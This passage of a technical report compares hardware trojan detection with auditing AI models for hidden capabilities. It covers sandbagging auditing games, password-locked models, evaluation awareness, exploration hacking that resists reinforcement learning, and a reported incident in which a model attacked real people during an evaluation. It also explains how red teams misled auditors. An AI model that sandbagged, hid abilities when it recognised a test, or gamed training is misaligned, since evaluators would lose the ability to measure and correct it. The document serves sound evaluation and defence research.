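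In the notation used earlier, the undeclared capabilities of a model M are C(M, E\*) − D, everything it can do under realistic conditions minus its declared capabilities. If R is the reference, then the most a comparison can reveal is

C(M, E\*) − C(R, E\*)

Comparing an agent with a reference misses any undeclared capability that the two share. The comparison can therefore find all of the agent's undeclared capabilities only if the reference has none of them, and nobody can be sure of that when the reference is a model trained on much of the internet.

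A base model used as the reference probably often has the undeclared capability already. Minder and colleagues cite earlier research finding that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities and seldom creates new ones. Kassem and colleagues found a feature that made a fine-tuned model give harmful advice, and adding it to the base model's activations made that model give harmful advice too. They concluded that the base model already had this capability in an inactive form. The test is not conclusive, because the added feature may itself supply part of the behaviour. Adding a different feature made a base model endorse a made-up rule about oven temperatures, which it is very unlikely to have learned before.

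An auditor could choose a different reference, but each option has a drawback. A version saved early in pretraining might lack the skill, but it would also lack much of what the finished model learned about history, grammar and chemistry, so the skill would be one difference among thousands. A weaker model has the same drawback. A competitor's model probably learned from similar text and may well have the skill too.

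The right reference would be a model trained the same way, but without the text that taught the skill. Building one would require repeating the pretraining and knowing beforehand which skill to leave out.

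## Hidden functions made to survive the test

Researchers have tested most detection methods on hidden functions that they placed at random or made little effort to hide. A real attacker would learn how testers look for trojans and choose one they are likely to miss. Zhang and colleagues did this with DeTrust, which evades VeriTrust and FANCI. AI agents add another difficulty because they may recognise a test.

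### What a detection rate averages over

A detection rate is an average over the trojans that somebody chose to include. Let q(t) be the probability that the attacker picks trojan *t*, and let d(t) be 1 if a test detects that trojan and 0 if it doesn't. Then

detection rate = Σ q(t) · d(t)

Developers of detection methods usually pick triggers at random, with every possible trigger equally likely. An attacker can instead use only trojans that the test never detects, those with d(t) = 0, and the detection rate falls to zero even though the test hasn't changed. There are usually many such trojans. If a circuit has 20 million possible triggers, a test with 99% trigger coverage still misses about 200,000 of them.

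The attacker still has to find such a trigger without knowing exactly which inputs the testers will use. *ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to choose triggers. Its attacker works in the foundry and knows the design and the type of test, but not the test patterns.

The study examined eight detection methods, four based on logic testing and four on side channels. The methods' developers had all evaluated them on random triggers. The study compared 100 random trojans with 100 chosen by the program on each of eight circuits, the largest of which had about 193,000 gates. Every trigger used four wires. The table shows the average share of trojans that the logic tests failed to activate.

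| Test patterns | Random trojans missed | Chosen trojans missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.5% | 96.4% |
| MERO | 79.8% | 90.0% |
| GA+SAT, a genetic search combined with a solver | 51.5% | 88.0% |
| TGRL (four circuits only) | 59.0% | 77.5% |
| TARMAC | 14.4% | 75.3% |
| All of these together | 14.4% | 64.4% |

The choice of trigger made the most difference to TARMAC, the best test, which activated about 86% of the trojans with random triggers but only 25% of those with deliberately chosen ones.

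Gohil and colleagues report that their trojans were 47 times as successful as random ones against TARMAC, a figure that averages eight separate ratios. On one processor, 1% of random trojans escaped detection and 87% of theirs did, a ratio of 87. On an encryption circuit the shares were 48% and 99%, a ratio of about 2. The ratio of the overall averages, 75.3% and 14.4%, is about 5.

Their figure for side-channel tests, 211, is a ratio rather than a success rate. It measures how much the chosen trojans reduced relative switching, which is a trojan's extra activity compared with the clean circuit's. The figure is for MaxSense, the best of the four side-channel methods, and nearly all of it comes from the encryption circuit, where the ratio was 1,668. The other seven circuits average about 2.9, and on two processors the chosen trojans were easier to see than the random ones. When the team repeated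 the comparison with industrial software that simulates power use, the encryption circuit's ratio fell to about 5. MaxSense's miss rates are more useful. With a detection limit of 10% relative switching, it missed 45% of random trojans and 83% of chosen ones.

These results may be somewhat unfair to the detectors. The team had to rewrite seven of the eight methods because no public code existed, and gave each method at most 24 hours to generate its patterns. TGRL's developers supplied its test patterns, but those patterns didn't match two of the four circuits.

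Trojans chosen by a learning program aren't always hard to find. TARMAC activated nearly all the trojans from another group's reinforcement-learning tool. A detector's score against one such program is therefore only an upper limit on how well it would do against the best attacker.

The same caution applies to Puschner and colleagues' microscope comparison, because a real attacker could have swapped only look-alike cells instead of altering cells at random positions.

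### A contest on 7 nm layouts

Designers can also try to prevent trojans by leaving an attacker in the foundry no room in the layout for extra gates and wires. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested such defences in a contest lasting several months, described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. Four blue teams, with 23 designers in total, spent about 3,240 hours protecting chip layouts, and a red team of three spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert trojans into them. The blue teams worked separately and anonymously, partly so that they wouldn't all settle on similar defences.

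The layouts were for a modern 7 nm manufacturing process, and the rules followed commercial practice. A protected layout had to meet every timing and manufacturing rule. Neither side could rely on filler or spare cells. Earlier defences often packed empty space with these, but an attacker can remove them without disturbing the chip. The attackers knew which memory elements held sensitive data, and the defenders got the altered layouts back to inspect.

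Even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The defenders averaged about 810 hours per team, fewer than the attackers spent, so this result is less bad for them than it looks from their total hours.

The contest tested whether attackers could insert a trojan into a protected layout, but the trojans didn't have to escape detection afterwards. Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that tests on the finished chips might have exposed the trojans. Still, most earlier studies of layout defences had not tried inserting one.

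### A game with sandbagging models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a similar contest with AI models, organised by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five language models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. Each team had three or four people, and a referee enforced the rules.

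Two of the five models were password-locked. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task with the password, which proved that it was hiding an ability and hadn't lost it. The other three models were harmless, and none could score more than five points below the model it was made from. The red team could give any model odd habits that might cause false alarms. It could also train models to defeat tests that examine only their answers, but not tests that read activations.

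The blue team had the full weights of all five models. It was not allowed to compare them with one another or try to identify the models they came from, because the exercise was meant to imitate an audit of a single model. It could compare each of them with one small model it knew to be harmless, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To win, it had to rate the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for every harmless model, and support its accusations with evidence that the referee found clear enough.

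The tasks were reasoning puzzles, code completion, difficult science questions, tic-tac-toe, and security exercises in which an agent searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text. In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read answers, vary prompts, and use linear probes. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

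| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on the security exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the trusted model, padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

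The blue team therefore classified one of five models correctly in phase one and two of five in phase two. Guessing by coin toss would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time, so the phase-one score could easily be bad luck. The estimates were probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded estimates above 90%.

After phase one, the blue team was wrongly confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. It most suspected Yew, which was the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing.

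### What misled the auditors

The red team had trained both sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers but plenty in the harmless models' answers, partly because it was looking for signs of deception. An AI agent reading the answers for the blue team judged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions to be suspiciously close to half. Yew's padding made it look like a larger model, so the blue team expected it to do better than it did.

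Changing the prompts gave equally misleading results. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 standing instructions, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than a harmless model. But some apparently irrelevant prompts (the set included Bible verses) also improved the harmless models, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The method succeeded only with Oak, whose score on the security exercises rose by eight points.

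Probes did better. The blue team built them by telling each model to make statements while playing an honest or a dishonest character, and recording how its activations differed between the two. The probes indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks, and no other model's probe scores were as consistently high.

However, double negatives and repeated answer options also set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. The blue team noticed this but couldn't correct for it. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers used a larger set after the game. The team sensibly ignored Oak's final-layer probe, which failed a basic check because its score didn't rise when they told Oak to underperform. After these problems, the team didn't trust the probes' result on Cedar, which was correct.

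In chip terms, the red team had made the measurement less sensitive by widening the spread of normal scores, without having to weaken the signal from Cedar. A foundry can't easily make clean chips more varied to hide a trojan, but anyone who trains a model can train it to behave in unusual ways.

### One correct demonstration

In phase two, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem that the suspect had failed. It then reran the whole task.

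Cedar improved sharply with the training. Its score on each task rose above the level it had reached with the password, and it gained more on tasks where it had been sandbagging more. The blue team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%.

It ran out of time before trying this on the security exercises, so it missed Oak. It trained Oak on other tasks, but this didn't affect the one where Oak was sandbagging. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration from the security exercises would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. Since the password raised it by only 13 points, the demonstration probably taught Oak something as well as revealing what it could already do.

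Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. The trusted model gained 10 points on some reasoning puzzles. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain, which makes some improvement likely even in a model with no hidden capability.

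One demonstration removed sandbagging more reliably than it identified which models were sandbagging. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a model can do, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a developer has been dishonest.

Taylor and colleagues also tried other methods once they knew the answers, including probes trained specifically on sandbagging, sparse autoencoders and random noise added to the weights. Noise improved the sandbaggers' best scores by about 9% on tasks where they were sandbagging and by about 4% where they weren't. Some of these methods looked useful, but because the researchers already knew the answers, the results aren't good evidence that a blind team would have won.

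The paper lists several other limits. There were only ten models, including five from an earlier trial game, and one blue team, which is too few to calculate a reliable detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, and all the tasks had clear right answers. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about when to fail. A model that decided by itself to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, or might resist training better than a password-locked one.

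### Other blind audits

The trial game shows how much detection depends on the opponent's effort. The red team barely tried to hide the sandbagging in those five models and didn't give the harmless ones distracting habits. In 40 person-hours, using only prompts and the models' answers, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and made no false accusations.

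Other audits differ in what the auditors know beforehand. Taylor and colleagues took their format from a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, in which auditors had to identify a hidden objective that a red team had trained into a model. That game had no harmless models designed to attract suspicion, so it didn't test whether auditors would wrongly flag one. Also in 2025, Egler and colleagues built an AI agent to detect malicious fine-tuning.

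Detection was more successful in two other exercises, but both were easier. Minder and colleagues' agent could compare each model with its base model, which the sandbagging game did not allow, and nobody had tried to disguise the training. The TrojAI detectors that made no mistakes were tested only on backdoors that nearly always worked.

These exercises differ too much to rank their methods. Auditors did best when they had a clean version to compare with or when the hidden functions worked reliably. They did worst when the opponent had prepared for their methods and planted false clues, as a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could also do.

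AI agents could make auditing games more informative by repeating an audit on hundreds of models. But in 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought people were still better than agents at detecting sandbagging.

### An agent that can recognise a test

An attacker could wire a hardware trojan to stay off while a chip's test pins are active, but would have to choose that signal in advance. A language model can detect a test from the wording of a task, an implausible company name or an oddly empty computer, even if nobody trained it to look for those clues. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It does not always show in the text a model produces. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it separately.

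Some current models often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was in one.

Other measures give much lower figures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for awareness of a test inside the model. The audit connected this awareness to a choice that Mythos 5.2 made in 43% of transcripts, and the figures for three other Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied whether models' reasoning reflects cues about preferences,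 found that 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. The rate depends on the model, the type of test and what the researchers count.

Some of what looks like awareness of being tested is only recognition of the test's format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) measured how well 37 open models could tell test conversations from real ones. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.5 for guessing. In a second set of prompts, some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well on the first set scored close to guessing.

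All these open models had 32 billion weights or fewer, so the scores are weak evidence about leading models. Size affected the scores less than training did, though. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, whereas a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

### Recognising a test and underperforming in it

An agent that recognises every test may still do its best in all of them. Suppose it takes a share r_test of test tasks for tests, and a share r_use of equally difficult tasks in ordinary use. Let s_aware be its average score when it thinks it is in a test and s_unaware its average score otherwise. If nothing else differs between testing and use, then

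score in tests − score in use = (r_test − r_use) · (s_aware − s_unaware)

With r_test at 96% and r_use at 6%, an agent that scores 40% when aware of a test and 70% when unaware has its ability understated by 27 points. If the two scores are equal, the test doesn't understate its ability at all, however often the agent recognises a test. A recognition rate such as 96% therefore can't show by itself that an evaluation is misleading. This is also the main complaint in cheema's essay, which argues that Anthropic measured how common awareness was but gave little idea of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

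To measure the effect, researchers have to change what the model believes about the situation and keep the task the same. Nayan and colleagues did this by adding a sentence to harmful requests. Across 35 models, average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% with a note that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% with a note that the situation was real. Perhaps any such note makes a model more careful, so the lower compliance with the grader note is not clear evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The study also found only weak relationships between how well a model recognises tests, how much it changes its behaviour and how easily researchers can control the effect.

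In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved less safely in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results substantially if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong.

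The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. A capability test could go wrong in the same way even if the agent wasn't trying to hide an ability. For example, an agent that mistook a hacking exercise for a test of restraint might stop early and get a low score.

Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. According to the review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness of being tested had little influence on the behavior of open reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. These studies mostly measured whether models behave safely, so they provide only indirect evidence about hidden abilities.

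*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that awareness of being evaluated can cause underperformance. It used prompts designed to induce this awareness and examined 2,419 cases in which a model then did badly. In 99.3% of them, the model's written reasoning discussed the evaluation or a plan to fail, and the model answered correctly once the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning from an ordinary run. The models clearly had the ability and were withholding it. But the experiment was set up to produce this behaviour, so it doesn't show how often models withhold an ability without such prompts.

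UK AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging by the end of 2025, although models could underperform when a prompt told them to, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because the sandbagging game showed that a blind audit can easily miss a model that underperforms without saying so.

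### Testing an agent that may know

The formula suggests two remedies. One is to make tests look more like ordinary use, which brings r_test closer to r_use. OpenAI does this by replaying real conversations through a new model before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the model took these replays for tests about as often as it did real conversations, and it took traditional evaluations for tests much more often. The method is harder to use for dangerous capabilities, because few ordinary conversations contain a serious attempt at something like breaking into a network.

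The other remedy is to make the agent behave as if it were not in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals. Hua and colleagues also knew what difference to look for, because they had trained the model to show it.

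If neither remedy works, an evaluator may be unable to reach a conclusion. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that those capabilities could be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

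A model can also wrongly conclude that it is in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

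A model's statement that it is in a test is therefore a poor guide to why it acted as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. A successful attack also proves that the agent has the capability, whatever it believed about its target.

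## Changing the model to expose what it withholds

An agent that recognises a test can adapt its answers. A tester can respond by changing the agent, for instance by disturbing its weights or training it further, and checking whether it then does better. Engineers have far fewer ways to change a chip, because they cannot rewire it once the foundry has made it.

### What engineers can change in a chip

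Designers can make trojans easier to trigger by adding test points, extra circuitry that gives testers more control over particular wires. *On the Difficulty of Inserting Trojans in Reversible Computing Architectures* (2017) mentions a group of techniques that make normally inactive wires switch more often. In one example, cited in *Homomorphic Data Isolation for Hardware Trojan Protection* (2015), the designers compared each wire's probability of changing value with a threshold to decide where to insert dummy flip-flops (one-bit memory elements).

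A few test points can make a large difference. Take the earlier example of a trigger with three independent one-in-a-thousand conditions, which a test of 100,000 random patterns has about one chance in 10,000 of activating. If a test point makes one of the conditions hold half the time, the probability per pattern rises to

0.5 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000005

and the test's chance of activating the trigger rises to about 5%. With test points on two of the three wires, the tester can expect about 25 activations. But every chip then has to include the extra circuitry, and an attacker in the foundry can see it in the layout and build the trigger from other wires.

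Surabhi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging*, proposed changing the finished chip by deliberately wearing out its transistors. While a transistor is on, the electric field inside it gradually creates defects, which raise its threshold voltage V_th. The current it can carry is roughly

I = (μ/2) · C · (W/L) · (V − V_th)²

where V is the supply voltage, μ describes how easily charge moves, and C, W and L depend on how the transistor was built. Its delay is proportional to 1/I. With a supply of 1.1 volts, for example, raising the threshold from 0.400 to 0.425 volts makes the transistor about 7.5% slower.

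A chip normally has enough spare time in each clock cycle to absorb such a delay. The method therefore also over-clocks the chip, which means running its clock too fast, so that some results arrive late and some output bits are wrong. A trojan slightly changes the delays and therefore the pattern of errors. The method has four steps:

1. Simulate the clean design at many clock speeds and 11 levels of wear, from none to the maximum.
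2. For each combination, count the output bits that wrongly change from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Then calculate both totals again, giving more weight to the more significant bits.
3. Train a classifier on these patterns, using only the clean design.
4. Put the suspect chip through the same conditions, and flag it if its errors don't fit the clean pattern.

Surabhi and colleagues tested this on three standard trojans in encryption circuits, each smaller than 1% of the circuit. For the easiest one, over-clocking alone missed the trojan in 73.7% of tests. Over-clocking combined with ageing never missed it, and passed the clean circuit in 99.3% of tests.

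The other two trojans were thousands of signal paths away from the slowest path, where timing errors appear first. With five inputs per decision, the classifier wrongly flagged the clean circuit about 24% of the time. With 160 inputs, it did so less than 0.3% of the time and caught the trojan every time. Adding manufacturing variation of up to 17% raised the false alarm rate to just under 1%.

All these chips were simulated, so it is unclear how well the method would work on real ones. The method needs a trusted design to simulate, but not a golden chip. Ageing also uses up part of a chip's life, so a buyer might prefer to test only a sample.

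### Adding noise to the weights

A model is a file, so a tester can copy it, damage the copy and still have the original. Taylor and colleagues describe a test for sandbagging, developed by Tice and colleagues, that adds random noise to the weights:

θ′ = θ + ε

Here θ is a weight and ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve of width σ. The tester tries several values of σ and calculates

improvement ratio = (best accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise)

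Adding noise to a model usually makes it perform worse, but it can raise the score of a sandbagging model. Such a model contains both an ability and something that suppresses it, and the score goes up if the noise disrupts the suppression first.

Some evidence suggests that the suppression is more fragile than the ability. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. The wrapper makes the abilities seem to have changed, but a little further training on a related task brings them back. However, noise may damage the ability before it breaks the wrapper.

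Tice and colleagues found that adding noise consistently distinguished sandbagging models from normal ones on multiple-choice tests. Later results are mixed. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to models prompted to sandbag, the best score was typically about twice the original. The gains were much smaller for the password-locked models from the auditing game, and individual results varied by more than the average difference between tasks with and without sandbagging.

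As in the auditing game, keeping the best of several results can make a model that withholds nothing seem to improve. Suppose a model gets 50% on a test of 100 questions, and noise has no real effect on its performance. The standard error is 5 percentage points. The best of ten independent runs would score about 58% on average, an improvement ratio of about 1.15. Using a longer test or retesting the best setting on new questions reduces this problem.

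Jang, Falck and colleagues had more success in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, to write subtly faulty code whenever a task imported a software library commonly used for AI safety tests. They then tried 31 noise levels with three sets of random numbers. On tasks with the library, the score rose at moderate noise levels before collapsing, while on other tasks it only fell. However, they added noise only to an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to make the model underperform. A tester who receives a finished model may not know which weights to disturb.

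### Training on correct answers

Instead of disturbing the weights at random, a tester can train the model to do the task properly:

1. Measure the model's score on a set of problems.
2. Get correct solutions to other problems of the same kind from a person, an answer key or another model.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those solutions, often going through them many times.
4. Measure the copy's score on problems that it didn't see during the training.

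To test how well this works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models for this purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Each one imitated a much weaker model when the password was missing, and the researchers tried to recover its full ability without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, required a few hundred. When the solutions came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model usually performed better than that model but worse than it did with the password, however many solutions it was trained on.

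These models may have been unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny networks with the password lock from the start, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked afterwards. The researchers did not try to imitate a developer who deliberately makes a model hard to fine-tune.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to unlock such models. According to Jang and colleagues, it found fine-tuning generally more effective than worked examples in the prompt. It also reported some success with anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. In the auditing game, this training almost eliminated refusals but mostly lowered test scores. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the earlier work succeeded because its training examples were closer to the tests.

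### Training by trial and reward

Some tasks have no correct solutions to train on, because nobody can do them well enough. If testers can still recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers and repeated this 50 times.

This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves 1% of problems will produce about six correct answers in a first round of 640 attempts, and training can make such answers more common. If it solves one in 100,000, the first round has a 99.4% chance of containing no correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden programming ability this way but much less of the mathematical ability, because the weak model that the locked model imitated was very bad at mathematics.

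A model could exploit this by never trying the answers that would earn a reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues studied it with GRPO, a common method that gives a model several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, while the other six earn 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others has about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the model.

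The model therefore resists best when all its attempts at a problem earn the same reward. Jang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B to follow different strategies on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The first was trained to choose any wrong answer, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. The second was trained to choose the shortest answer, and its accuracy stayed flat even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first.

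They also trained models to underperform only in certain situations. The programming model passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when a task included the safety-testing library. Reinforcement learning didn't change the lower figure. Another model, which could search for information, underperformed when a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation, for example by searching for "biology studies" instead of the name of the virus in the question. During reinforcement learning, it improved on questions without the tag and got worse on questions with it.

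Training on correct solutions unlocked both models. The biology model needed only ten training steps. The programming model needed about 100, using solutions from a smaller, weaker model with 4 billion weights. Those solutions probably worked because the team had kept only the good ones. This suggests that testers could use the same method on tasks where a weak model occasionally succeeds and they can check its solutions.

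Testers can also make reinforcement learning harder to resist by giving partial credit. If attempts pass different parts of a test, they can earn different rewards, and the model can learn from those differences. Jang and colleagues found resistance harder to achieve on programming tasks with several test cases than on multiple-choice questions.

These models resisted because the researchers had trained them to. To see whether other models might also resist, Jang and colleagues put 12 leading models in a simulated evaluation with files explaining that the models were in training. The models deliberately underperformed to avoid being changed in 17.9% of trials when the files gave the least information and in 23.3% when they gave the most. No training took place, so the trials show that some models will attempt this strategy, but not that they could sustain it during training.

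### Telling revealing from teaching

When training raises a model's score, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish these cases.

The first sign that a model already had a capability is how little training it needed to show it. The answers to 300 four-option questions contain at most 600 bits of information, about as much as 75 characters of plain text. That is far too little to teach the material for an exam covering many subjects, so if a model does well on new questions after training on those answers, it must have known most of the material already. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to formally define teaching and elicitation.

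Learning speed is evidence of prior knowledge even when the fine-tuning data includes the facts themselves. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) taught a model the identification codes for terms in a medical vocabulary. The model learned codes sooner and faster if its original training had left strong traces of them. Its score before fine-tuning might not show this difference, because the model could get a code wrong whether it half knew it or didn't know it at all.

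The second kind of evidence is improvement on unrelated tasks. Training a model on chemistry shouldn't teach it to break into computers, but it might stop the model from underperforming in general. After training on one science solution, Cedar, which sandbagged on many tasks, improved by 17 percentage points on the security exercises and by 41 points on tic-tac-toe. Training on other tasks did not have this effect on Oak, which sandbagged only on the security exercises.

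A model may therefore be sandbagging even if it doesn't improve on other tasks. Improvement on other tasks doesn't prove sandbagging either. When Taylor and colleagues trained their trusted model on one programming solution, it gained 10 points on some reasoning puzzles, as much as when they trained it on a solution to one of the puzzles.

The tester therefore also needs the third kind of evidence, how much honest models gain from the same training. Harmless models in the auditing game sometimes gained 10 points, so a gain of that size is weak evidence that a model is withholding ability. Ideally, the tester would compare the suspect with several honest models of similar size and ability, but models known to be honest may be hard to find.

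Suppose two models each score 40% on a 200-question programming test. One is doing its best and the other is withholding some of its ability. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Honest model | Withholding model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, before training | 40% | 40% |
| Programming, after one solution | 46% | 70% |
| Programming, after 1,000 solutions | 68% | 72% |
| Science, before training | 50% | 50% |
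| Science, after one programming solution | 52% | 68% |

After 1,000 solutions, the models' programming scores are nearly the same, but how quickly they improved shows which one was withholding. The withholding model made 30 of its 32 points of improvement after one solution, while the honest model made 6 of its 28. With 200 questions, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 5 points, so chance could easily explain the honest model's first gain but not the withholding model's. The 30-point gain is also three times the 10 points that harmless models sometimes gained. The rise in the withholding model's science score is further evidence that it was withholding.

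But an honest model could also produce the results in the right-hand column. Perhaps it had answered in the wrong format in both tests, and one solution made the required format clear. This evidence can show that the model already had the ability, but not whether the ability was latent or concealed.

Training can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. *An empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* reports an experiment in which some models had standing instructions to sandbag. Training broadly weakened their ability to follow standing instructions, which made it look as if it had fixed the sandbagging. It hadn't made the models less willing to sandbag, so it might not work on a model that sandbags without being told to.

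### What a safety decision needs

A developer deciding whether to release a model may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Suppose the developer considers a score above 60% on the programming test dangerous. If anyone can download the weights and train the model on 1,000 solutions, both models in the example are too dangerous to release. If customers can only send prompts, the honest model's 46% is acceptable, but the other model's 70% is not, because it might start using its full ability at any time.

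Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a general form of this approach. The developer replaces the untrusted model in the evaluation with one that is at least as dangerous, such as a copy trained to do the harmful task as well as possible. If even that model can't cause serious harm, the developer doesn't need to know what the original withheld. The result can go out of date, though, if better training methods or agent software appear after the release.

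The developer also has to be confident that the training brought out everything the model was withholding. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might perform well when it recognises training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct solutions to train on and no reliable way to judge the model's attempts.

A higher score alone doesn't prove concealment. The evidence is stronger if a change that contains no information about the task switches the ability on or off. Oak's password was a change in indentation: Oak did better on the security exercises when the description of its tools was indented by two spaces instead of four. Even this isn't conclusive, since honest models can also be sensitive to irrelevant details of a prompt. A model's written reasoning can prove concealment if it describes a plan to fail, as it did in the models that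 Jang and colleagues trained.

For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging. They still want better detection, partly to check that the removal works. Detection also matters because a model that has concealed one ability may be concealing others, including some for which the testers have no solutions to train on.

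## What can be proved about hidden functions

All the methods so far can miss a hidden function if the tester tries the wrong inputs, measures the wrong thing or trains the model on the wrong tasks. A proof would cover every input. Chip engineers routinely produce such proofs for their designs, but for AI models, cryptographers have proved that an attacker can build backdoors that no practical test would detect.

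### Proving that two circuits agree

Formal equivalence checking compares two versions of a design, such as the engineers' source code and the netlist that software produced from it. The checker gives both versions the same inputs and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if the two differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates output 1. If it proves that none exists, the two versions produce the same outputs for every input.

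Take the small circuit used earlier to compare UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI. Its intended function is d₁ AND d₂, and the infected version is

f = (d₁ AND d₂) OR (t₁ AND t₂ AND d₂)

The two differ only when d₁ = 0 and d₂ = t₁ = t₂ = 1. The solver derives this from the logic instead of trying inputs until the combination comes up. In a circuit this simple, it would find a trigger with 64 wires about as easily as one with two, although random tests would practically never activate the 64-wire trigger.

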